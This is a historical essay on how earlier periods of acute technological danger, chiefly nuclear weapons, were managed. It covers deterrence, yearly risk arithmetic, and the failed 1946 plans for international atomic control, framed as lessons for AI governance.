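# How earlier periods of acute technological danger ended, and what they suggest for AI

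## What makes a period acutely dangerous, and what counts as a way out

In several periods since 1945, a new weapon has made catastrophe likely enough to alarm the people in charge of it. The first began with the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles followed, and in October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Alarm rose again in the early 1980s. Over the same decades, several states prepared to use disease as a weapon. Some of these dangers later shrank, and some of those have since grown again.

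In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda writes that people who think artificial intelligence could be catastrophic look to this history as a precedent for managing a sharp technological break. They see vast spending, fear of an arms race and early calls for international control in both cases.

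### The bomb and the material it needs

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from the nucleus, the dense core of an atom. In fission, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons. These can split other nuclei, and if enough of the right material is close enough together, they start a chain reaction. Physicists call the smallest amount that can sustain the reaction a critical mass. The Hiroshima bomb reached it by shooting one piece of uranium into another. Modern weapons use chemical explosives to squeeze a ball of uranium or plutonium until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction, as the Union of Concerned Scientists explains in *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* (2016).

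The early fission bombs greatly increased the destruction one aircraft could cause. In March 1945, more than 300 American bombers set out to burn Tokyo and killed over 100,000 people. That August, a single aircraft destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to create the heat and pressure at which light hydrogen nuclei fuse, and fusion releases more energy still. The first, which the United States tested in 1952, yielded 10 megatons (equal to ten million tons of TNT), about 670 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Weapons*.

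The hard part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form a bomb requires. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating the two is slow and expensive. Ordinary power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 90% or more (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fissile Materials Basics*, 2009). Plutonium barely occurs in nature. Reactors produce it by irradiating uranium, and chemists then extract it from the spent fuel. Extraction is easier than enrichment, but the fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

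The historian Alex Wellerstein calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that about 80% of the roughly $1.9 billion spent on the American wartime bomb program through 1945 went to plants for fissile material. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4%. By Wellerstein's account, Germany was not far behind in scientific understanding but never came near an industrial program.

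Manhattan Project scientists already understood, as Panda notes, that the bomb had no essential secret that a government could keep. Determined states would work out the physics, but they would still need ore, reactors and enrichment plants. Inspectors can look for these and measure what passes through them. But a commercial plant that enriches uranium for power stations can, with some rearrangement, enrich it for bombs.

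### Deterrence and the temptation to strike first

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from attacking by threatening a cost greater than any possible gain. The American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had until then been to win wars and would from then on be to avert them. The threat works only if the weapons are always ready. Martin Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, therefore calls deterrence a gamble that people will never do what they are always prepared to do. (Hellman is a Stanford engineer, best known as an inventor of public-key cryptography, who turned to nuclear risk.)

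In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Albert Wohlstetter argued that hydrogen bombs on both sides would not guarantee deterrence, as many people in the 1950s assumed they would. He distinguished a first strike, launched while the other side's forces are still intact, from a second strike, the retaliation the victim can still deliver afterwards, and argued that only the ability to deliver a second strike deters an attack. A journalist had claimed that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it.

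Survival was one of six requirements Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force. The force also had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, and its commanders had to be able to decide to retaliate and communicate that decision. The weapons then had to reach enemy territory, get through the air defenses, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. A force that fails any one of these requirements has no second-strike capability, however many bombs it includes.

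Where second-strike forces are weak, fear alone can start a war. Even if neither of two governments wants to attack, each knows that whoever strikes first would fare much better. Each therefore has some reason to fear an attack, and some reason to think the other fears one too, and a government that expects an attack may decide to strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling examined whether these fears could compound and multiply a small initial chance of attack, even between two rational players who both understood the predicament.

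The opposite condition is strategic stability, in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted a definition in 1990, which the Carnegie Endowment (2019) summarizes as the absence of incentives for any country to launch a first nuclear strike. Masahiro Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* gives a stricter definition, which also requires that neither side have an incentive to enlarge its nuclear forces. Rivals can meet the first condition but not the second if each has a secure retaliatory force and still has reason to build more weapons.

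### Germs, toxins and chemicals

Chemical weapons are manufactured poisons, such as chlorine, mustard gas or the nerve agent sarin. They act by contact or inhalation, often within minutes, and an attacker needs large quantities to cover a large area. Biological weapons are living microbes or viruses that cause disease. They multiply inside the victim, so a very small dose can cause illness. Symptoms take days to appear, so victims may not know at first that they have been attacked. Some agents, such as smallpox, pass from person to person and could spread back to the country that released them, while others, such as anthrax, hardly spread between people.

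Toxins fall in between. Living things produce them (botulinum toxin comes from a bacterium, ricin from the castor bean), but they are poisons and do not reproduce, so they harm only the people exposed to them.

For anyone trying to control biological weapons, the important difference from the atomic bomb is that they require no scarce starting material. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, with fermenters much like those that vaccine makers use, whereas every bomb program must acquire a large quantity of weapons-grade uranium.

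### Danger as a yearly probability

A period of acute danger is a stretch of years in which the yearly chance, p, of a catastrophe from one technology is unusually high. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that "the probability of a nuclear war" has no meaning unless one specifies a length of time. If p stays constant, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is (1−p)ⁿ.

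| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of surviving 80 years | Years until survival is only an even bet |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 2% | about 14 |
| 1% | about 45% | about 69 |
| 0.2% | about 85% | about 346 |
| 0.1% | about 92% | about 693 |

Eighty years is roughly a lifetime and roughly the time since Hiroshima. The 0.2% row is Hellman's own example in *Rethinking National Security*. A risk of one in 500 a year sounds remote, but over the life of a child born today it adds up to close to one in six, the odds in Russian roulette.

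The table also shows that a peaceful record is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the risk of nuclear war were 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would be about 92%. At 1% a year, it would still be about 45%. People have disagreed since 1962 about which figure is closer to the truth.

A constant p is a simplification, because one year's danger depends partly on what happened the year before. A bad crisis may frighten governments into taking precautions, or it may leave them more hostile. *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), a column in the Oman Observer, makes this point when it describes the likelihood of nuclear war as a matter of both independent and interdependent probabilities. We can account for this by giving each year its own p, estimated on the assumption that the world has survived until then, and multiplying the yearly chances of survival together.

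The risk does seem to have varied greatly over time. Hellman judges that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the risk of nuclear war in the 66 years after 1955, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. If that is right, the month was about eighty times as dangerous as the average one. With an annual risk of 0.1%, the chance of surviving eighty years would be 92%. Raising the risk to 20% in just one of those years would lower that chance to about 74%. Preventing one such crisis, or making it safer, can therefore reduce the total risk more than decades of small improvements in quiet years.

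Yearly figures suit what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a state risk, which grows with the time spent in a given condition, such as living with missiles on alert. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* contrasts this with a step risk, which comes from moving into a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The spread of a weapon to another country has elements of both, because the weapon's arrival causes upheaval and the danger then continues for as long as the weapon remains.

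### What an exit is

An exit is a lasting fall in p, whatever caused it. It may be partial, and later events may reverse it. "Lasting" is the most important part of the definition, because a temporary fall improves the long-run chance of survival much less. Suppose p is 1% and a thaw in relations lowers it to 0.1% for twenty years, before it returns to 1% for the next sixty. The chance of surviving all eighty years is then about 54%, compared with 45% if there had been no thaw and 92% if p had stayed at 0.1%.

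Even a successful exit leaves some danger behind. At a steady risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through a thousand years is only about 37%. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on threats to humanity's survival, sets the more demanding goal of reaching a place where the risk "is low and stays low". The essay *What is existential security?* takes this to mean that the total risk across all future time must be low. No constant annual risk above zero can meet that requirement, but a shrinking one can. If the annual risk began at 0.1% and fell by a hundredth of its value each year, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe would be about 90%.

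David Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) models a future in which humanity faces a high risk r of existential catastrophe in each of N centuries and a much lower risk afterwards. The chance of getting through the high-risk centuries is (1−r)ᴺ. At 20% a century, that is 51% for three centuries and 11% for ten. Thorstad thinks the later fall to a low level probably will not happen, but his doubt is about all threats to human survival combined. The yearly danger from a single weapon can still fall for some decades, and the postwar record can only provide evidence about these smaller declines.

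Nobody can observe p directly, and the number of warheads is a poor substitute for it. The world's stock peaked at over 60,000 in the mid-1980s, more than twenty years after the month that Hellman considers the most dangerous. It has since fallen by about three quarters, but the yearly chance of war has not necessarily fallen by the same proportion. As Wohlstetter's ten bombers show, a small force that cannot survive an attack gives the other side a reason to strike early and its owner a reason to use it before losing it, so a cut that left both sides with a few exposed weapons could raise p. The number of warheads does affect how much destruction a war would cause, and probably the chance of accident or theft. To judge the chance that someone starts a war, it is more useful to ask what a leader would gain by going first, how much time there would be to check a warning, and how often the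 rivals find themselves in a crisis.

### Four routes out

Governments have tried to lower p in four main ways, and each has had at least one serious test.

One way out is to stabilize the standoff. The rivals remain armed enemies, but neither gains by striking first and neither is likely to start a war by mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union moved in this direction in the 1960s and 1970s by building missiles that could survive an attack, setting up a direct line between their capitals and negotiating limits on strategic weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aimed to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb, also fits here because each new nuclear state adds another standoff to keep stable.

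Rivals can also become less hostile to each other. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons, but neither plans for a war against the other. The United States and the Soviet Union eased their hostility to a limited extent during the détente of the 1970s, and much further as the Cold War ended between 1985 and 1991.

Renunciation goes further, because a state gives up a whole class of weapon, with or without a treaty. Biological weapons are the test case. The United States abandoned them on its own in 1969, and an international ban opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the ban but secretly expanded its program.

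The remaining route, common ownership, would take the dangerous technology out of national hands. If an international body owned the uranium and ran the plants, no government could build a bomb without first seizing them, and the seizure would warn everyone else. The United States proposed such a plan in 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, when it was still the only country with the bomb. The negotiations had failed by the end of 1949.

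## 1944 to March 1946: the plan for an international atomic authority

The idea of putting the atomic bomb under international control began as a wartime argument among the few people who knew that the United States was building one. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined them after escaping from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. The following year he urged first Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the project and to begin negotiating over control of the bomb.

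Bohr (1950), in *Open Letter to the United Nations*, published long extracts from the memorandum he had written for Roosevelt in 1944. He argued that work on the bomb had taken less effort than anyone expected and that the methods kept improving. Without an agreement, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He thought customary measures would not stop a secret competition. States would have to open their industry and even their military preparations to one another, and none would do so without a guarantee of common security. He was especially insistent about timing, and in a second memorandum, of March 1945, he warned that an offer made late, after much weapons work, would look like "an attempt at coercion". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period for lessons about governing new technologies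 such as AI, point out that the 1944 memorandum did not explain how control would operate, including its stages, verification, the handling of raw materials and what to do with existing weapons.

Bohr failed to persuade Churchill, who wanted an Anglo-American monopoly. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr (1944) worried that he had given the prime minister the wrong impression at their meeting. In September 1944, at Hyde Park in New York, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed not to approach the rest of the world about the bomb. Their agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* ("tube alloys" was the code name for the bomb project), also called for enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians.

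### Inspection and stages

Roosevelt did not show the agreement to his advisers. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, guessed at its contents and was alarmed. He thought a secret monopoly might drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary efforts to build its own bomb. That September, he and James Conant, another senior science official, wrote a memorandum for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they expected that the Soviets could have a bomb within three or four years. They proposed that all countries exchange scientific information freely under an international organization, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, industrial plant or military facility in the world. The proposal would have created an institution to enforce the openness Bohr wanted, but neither Bush nor Stimson ever sent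 it to Roosevelt. In October Bush took up the long-term control of biological warfare, which he could discuss more openly. He and Conant meant this as a trial run for the rules they would recommend for the bomb, according to *Biological warfare Vannevar Bush's entering wedge* (2012).

Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945, heard conflicting advice. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, though they needed only four. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to use the American monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. Stimson had also hoped for a time to get concessions in exchange for the bomb, but by September he had changed his mind. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) recommended approaching the Soviets, even though Stimson still wanted them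 to grant their citizens more liberty. It suggested that the United States might offer to stop all weapons work if the Soviets did the same, and to impound its existing bombs. Stimson wanted the United States to make the proposal directly because he expected the Soviets to distrust any proposal from a large conference.

Truman never fully committed himself to the idea. Byrnes, meanwhile, took the implied threat of the bomb to a foreign ministers' meeting in London and came home with almost nothing. In November he asked Bush for a plan, and the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* sets out its three stages:

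1. All nations open their research laboratories to foreign scientists.
2. They exchange practical knowledge, such as industrial uses, while the United Nations sets up an inspection system.
3. They agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, and inspectors check that nobody diverts material to bombs.

Bush's main addition was to divide the plan into stages, so that the United States could check whether the other side was cooperating before risking anything more valuable. He also routed the plan through the United Nations, which Stimson had specifically advised against.

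Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Groves and Bush (1945) suggested that it keep producing fissile material but announce, at a suitable point in the talks, that it would store the material as bars and not assemble it into bombs. Inspectors could later confirm this. The United States would lose only the ability to use the material immediately, and other countries would have less reason to fear a sudden attack.

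On 15 November Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada issued a declaration based largely on Bush's plan. They accepted that no single nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons, and that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression (Truman Library, 1945). They called for a United Nations commission that would work in stages, completing each one before starting the next. Stalin agreed to the commission in December, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. The United States now needed a detailed proposal to put before the commission.

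### Why a ban and inspectors would not be enough

Byrnes gave the job to a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, which appointed five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, and three executives, from a telephone company, a chemical company and an electrical manufacturer. They worked almost full-time for seven weeks and produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

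The consultants began with the popular demand to outlaw the bomb. They argued that much of the process of making atomic power is the same as that of making bombs. If each nation kept its own mines and plants and promised not to build weapons, other nations would have to rely on its promise. Because a secretly built bomb was most useful in a surprise attack, fear of a broken promise would grow and tempt governments to start secret programs.

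The consultants tried to make inspection, the obvious remedy, work but gave up on it as the main safeguard. Guarding a single gaseous diffusion enrichment plant against theft by its own government would take an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of scientists and probably students. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that able scientists would take a job policing and auditing, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads. Every awkward question from a foreign inspector would also be a public accusation of bad faith against a government whose cooperation the system needed.

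Their objection was to inspecting rival national programs. They still wanted inspection, but of something small enough to inspect.

### What the Authority would own and run

The consultants thought the problem could be narrowed because every route to a bomb began with uranium. Thorium was more common, but turning it into an explosive required a fairly substantial amount of uranium. Rich deposits of either metal occurred only in special geological conditions. The consultants also thought people might never achieve fusion on Earth. The hydrogen bomb proved them wrong six years later, but their argument about uranium still held because that bomb depends on fission.

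The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, mine them, refine the ore and keep the stocks. The Authority alone would carry out dangerous activities, meaning any that solved, or with small changes could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material, and building the weapon. Its monopoly would include research on atomic explosives, so that no government could get ahead of it.

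Under this arrangement, according to the chapter in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, any uranium mine or enrichment plant that did not belong to the Authority would be illegal whatever its owner said about it, so inspectors would no longer have to judge what it was for. Finding an illegal operation is easier than proving that a lawful one is being misused. The consultants believed that a secret program large enough to be a threat would need so many separate and conspicuous operations that no state could hide them all. Much of the remaining inspection would happen during other work, as geologists surveyed for ore and engineers visited national reactors to give advice. The consultants also expected a body that developed a new industry to attract better people than one that only policed it.

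States and private firms could do the rest under license, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and, in time, generating power. But a power reactor needs a good deal of fissile material, and the consultants considered it safe only if the Authority had first "denatured" the fuel by adding something that made it useless for bombs but still usable in reactors. They acknowledged that a state with complex equipment and considerable skill could remove the additive, and guessed that it would need two or three years to turn one reactor's fuel into a few bombs.

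Diluting uranium fuel with enough uranium-238 makes it unusable in a bomb until someone enriches it again, so Zaidi and Dafoe go too far when they state that denaturing is not technically possible. They are right about the plutonium from power reactors, which a competent designer can use despite its mixture of isotopes. This was a serious flaw in the plan, because the consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from national reactors burning denatured fuel. Without reliable denaturing, the Authority would have had to run many of those reactors itself or post inspectors at them, and the consultants had already explained why inspectors could not be the main protection.

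### Seizure as a warning

The consultants accepted that an international agency could not defend a plant it owned in Russia or Tennessee, because a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token" against the army of the surrounding country. They relied instead on what other countries could do after a country seized a plant.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that the Authority spread its mines, plants and stocks among nations to maintain a "strategic balance." If one government seized the facilities on its territory, other nations would have similar facilities on theirs and need not fall behind. The report estimated, in a chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, that the aggressor would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. Other countries could use that time to prepare, alone or together. The seizure itself would be a clear warning, because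 no government could explain away sending troops to take over an international plant.

If the plan had worked, it would have removed much of the temptation to strike first, because no government would have had finished bombs to use in the first hours of a crisis. But if the system had collapsed, the plan would only have delayed an arms race. Several countries would have had plants on their own territory to seize, and each would have had reason to start building bombs at once in case the others already had. The plan also called for denaturing the stocks where practicable, so the year's notice depended partly on a method that did not work for plutonium. The consultants did not settle who would have to act on the warning, or how. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, made punishment central to his version.

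### Handing over the American monopoly

The plan still required the United States to give up what it already had. The consultants wanted the Authority to take control of raw materials first, and left the timing of most later steps to negotiation. Acheson's committee suggested that secrets also be released in stages. The United States would have to disclose some theory during the United Nations talks, and most of the remaining science when the Authority was founded. It would share industrial know-how when the Authority began to run plants, and the design of the bomb last. The committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might save as much as a year for a country that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb.

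The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened, or by any particular date. If the plan broke down partway, the plants would still be on American territory, and the consultants assured their readers that the country would remain in a favorable position. That assurance helped the plan's chances in Washington but made it harder for Moscow to accept. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists early, while the United States kept its arsenal and could add to it. The United States would have taken a much smaller risk, that of sharing information it could not take back.

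Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that other nations could at present rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret programs of their own. Yet they treated the schedule as a matter for diplomats, on the view that it might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked. That distinction is hard to maintain, because the plan could not work unless the Soviet Union joined. The consultants did not commit the United States to Stimson's offer to halt weapons work or to the proposal by Groves and Bush to store fissile material as bars, either of which would have made the interim less unequal.

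### Why officials took it seriously

The plan would have put mines and factories in every major country under a world body, a much deeper intrusion than anything in the new United Nations Charter. Zaidi and Dafoe give four reasons why it still won support. First, Hiroshima had shown what one bomb could do, and many people expected the next major war to destroy dozens of cities. (Many also expected cheap electricity and new medicines, so an outright ban on atomic energy was unattractive.) Second, the war had just ended, and ordinary diplomacy seemed to have failed. Third, governments were already building new international institutions, and the United States was in a position to shape them. Fourth, the atomic scientists, who were suddenly famous, organized a campaign for international control.

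The choice of people also helped. Oppenheimer brought the support of the scientists, Acheson that of much of the State Department, and Lilienthal that of New Deal liberals. Byrnes, by contrast, had tried to make atomic policy in late 1945 without consulting some powerful senators and congressmen, who then undermined him.

Some of this support was shallow. Byrnes set up the committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his own department. Other officials thought that negotiations would be popular and that the Soviet Union would get the blame if the talks failed. The public feared the bomb, but in polls in September 1945 about 70% of Americans, and more than 90% of the members of Congress questioned, opposed sharing atomic secrets. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring that had been after those secrets, and support for international control fell sharply while the consultants were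 still writing their report. When Byrnes published it, he described it as a basis for discussion, not as American policy.

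## June 1946 to 1949: the Baruch Plan and the failure of international control

Truman chose Bernard Baruch to speak for the United States in March 1946, as Acheson's committee was finishing its report. Baruch was 75, had made a fortune on Wall Street and had advised presidents of both parties. Above all, Congress trusted him. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, reports that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once he had put in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for a report that others had written, and he picked bankers and businessmen as his associates. The consultants declined to continue under him, partly to stay free to criticize his policy.

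### What Baruch changed

Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, at the opening session of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The plan kept most of the consultants' design, with an international Authority that would control every dangerous activity. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) contains the full speech.

Baruch's main addition was a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offenses ranging from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could order sanctions or military action, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto the order. Baruch proposed that no veto should protect a country that broke the atomic rules. He reasoned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve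 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left too little time for debate. The consultants had made a similar estimate but thought a year's warning was useful.

When the two groups met, Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed the idea. They conceded that their plan would only provide a warning, but argued that nobody could have absolute security. The commentator Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they judged necessary, including going to war, regardless of any vote at the United Nations. On that view, the clause gained the United States almost nothing. For the Soviet Union, which expected to lose most United Nations votes, it meant agreeing in advance that a majority of American allies could authorize action against it. The United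 States had insisted on a veto over the use of force when governments drafted the Charter in 1945, because it would not let other countries send its troops to war. Delegates applauded Baruch's speech, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Baruch also left more to private industry than the consultants did, who wanted the Authority to mine and refine all uranium itself. He said that the pattern of control should depend on local conditions and should disturb existing private, corporate and state arrangements as little as possible. He improved on the consultants on one technical point by warning that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

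Baruch wanted an early survey of Soviet uranium as part of a survey of the world's uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Soviet survey as a central element of his plan, but the consultants had already made control of raw materials "an essential prerequisite for all further progress". The consultants had also allowed for a delay in American disarmament, leaving the date open. Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock when an adequate system of control was operating.

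### Gromyko's answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty, which the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) summarized in a cable that evening. Under the treaty, governments would promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months. One committee would organize the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods, and another would work out how to police the ban.

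| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and dangerous plants | Authority owns or leases them and runs them | Authority controls them, with more room for private mining and refining | Stay in national hands |
| First step | Survey and control of raw materials | The same | Ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Date left to negotiation | Disposed of once control is working | Destroyed within three months |
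| Response to a violation | Other countries get a warning and decide | Agreed penalties, with no veto | National laws and the Security Council, with the veto |

Only the United States had any bombs, so it alone would have given anything up in those three months. The draft treaty left each country to punish violators under its own laws. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting on 31 July that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. But he insisted on keeping the veto, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any sanctions against itself. In 1947 it accepted periodic inspections of the plants that countries declared, but it rejected permanent inspectors, and its proposals contained almost nothing about finding secret plants.

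### The vote of 30 December 1946

The Atomic Energy Commission approved its report backing the American approach on 30 December 1946, with ten countries in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian delegation reported the approval in a cable that day, and a New York Herald Tribune story of the next morning, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, confirms it. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, at one point place the vote in the Security Council, and Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, dates it to 31 December. The Commission sent its report to the Security Council on 31 December, which probably explains the confusion.

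No country had a veto in the Commission, which could only make recommendations, although some writers describe the two abstentions as an effective veto. The political result was still clear. Gromyko objected that the proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter and, as he had argued in June, that a ban on the weapons should come first. Baruch had argued in his text, which Gromyko cabled to Moscow that June (Wilson Center, 1946), that a ban alone could not ensure that countries used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes.

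Baruch resigned after the vote. The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent the subject back to the Commission in March 1947. By May 1948 the Commission had written two more reports, and in the last it acknowledged deadlock. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its endorsement was not binding. The Assembly suspended the Commission's work in November 1949.

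### Why the talks failed

Stalin probably did not want an agreement that would have stopped him from building a bomb. After Hiroshima he committed the Soviet Union fully to its own program and expected either to catch up or to make up the difference with larger conventional forces. He also opposed admitting foreign inspectors. Four decades later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, a recollection Zaidi and Dafoe cite from the historian David Holloway's work on Soviet policy. The introduction to the Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* gives a slightly more cautious account, in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

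Many American officials saw little urgency either, because they expected the Soviet Union to take years to build a bomb. Wu found that American estimates ranged from 5 to 25 years. Groves believed the Soviets lacked high-grade uranium ore and could not quickly learn to exploit poor ore. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, he was still assuring magazine readers that the Soviets lacked the precision industry to repeat the Manhattan Project. Officials who expected the monopoly to last that long had little to lose from holding out for their own terms. Baruch came to think the United States could get what it wanted by insisting because, as Williams quotes him, "we've got it and they haven't".

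The United States had fewer atomic bombs than most of these officials knew. American war planners assumed in January 1946 that they could use 196, but the country had about seven. Secrecy was so tight that even Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were. The Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, so military planners were relying on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army. The diplomat Bernhard Bechhoefer, whom Wu cites, later wrote that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance of the American plan would have left the United States "naked". He thought this might explain why the Americans never said exactly when they would give up their bombs.

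Wallace made the sharpest criticism of the order of the stages, in a letter to Truman in July 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the Americans did not know, which was how far its atomic research had got and how much uranium and thorium it had. The plan required Moscow to reveal both at the start, after which Washington would decide whether to continue. The United States, meanwhile, would keep its bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world until late in the process. Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper, similarly complained that the Americans could go on making bombs during most of the transition. The United States also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, a few weeks after Baruch's speech. Wallace's letter became public in September, and Truman dismissed him after he gave a speech criticizing policy towards Moscow.

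Domestic politics made these problems harder to fix. Truman had chosen Baruch largely to reassure Congress, and Baruch then told the public so often that his position on the veto was essential that he had little room to compromise. During the same months, Congress was writing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Wu describes as prohibiting the sharing of industrial information with other countries until Congress had declared that effective international safeguards existed. The scientists who had campaigned for international control also spent much of their energy on the fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American program. These pressures explain the rigidity of the American offer better than they explain the Soviet refusal.

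Relations were worsening throughout for other reasons. The two governments quarreled over Poland, Romania and Germany, and in March 1946 Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past the withdrawal date Moscow had agreed to. American officials also knew about Soviet atomic spying. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised Gromyko's delegation, thought that an international authority would probably be an American one in practice. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

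### The transparency–security trade-off

Two governments that both want to disarm may still be unable to agree on how to check each other. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a model of this problem in 2020, and Zaidi and Dafoe apply it to the 1946 talks. In the model, both rivals would save money and run less risk if they armed less, but neither will sign an agreement unless it can detect secret arming by the other in time to respond. Inspectors looking for cheating, however, also learn where the inspected state keeps its weapons and factories and how well it defends them. If that knowledge would help an enemy attack, the inspected state may be safer refusing the agreement and paying for the arms race.

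A simplified version uses two thresholds, a and b, for m, the amount that inspectors can see. If m is below a, cheating would probably succeed, so the other side will not sign. If m is above b, the inspected state is too exposed, so it will not sign. An agreement is therefore possible only if a is no higher than b. If a state's weapons could survive an attack even by an enemy who knew where they were, b is high and the state can accept more inspection. When cheating is slow and conspicuous, a is low and less inspection is enough.

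For the Soviet Union in 1946, b was very low. It had no atomic weapons to retaliate with, its first experimental reactor was still under construction, and its program depended on a small number of sites. The United States had bombers and bases, but when American planners tried to choose targets, they found they lacked the intelligence to do so. An honest survey of Soviet mines and plants would have given them much of the target list they were missing. Wallace's two cards were therefore valuable to Moscow for more than bargaining, because American ignorance was one of the few things protecting the Soviet program.

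This fear had some basis. Several American generals and some journalists and intellectuals favored using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attack on its nuclear facilities.

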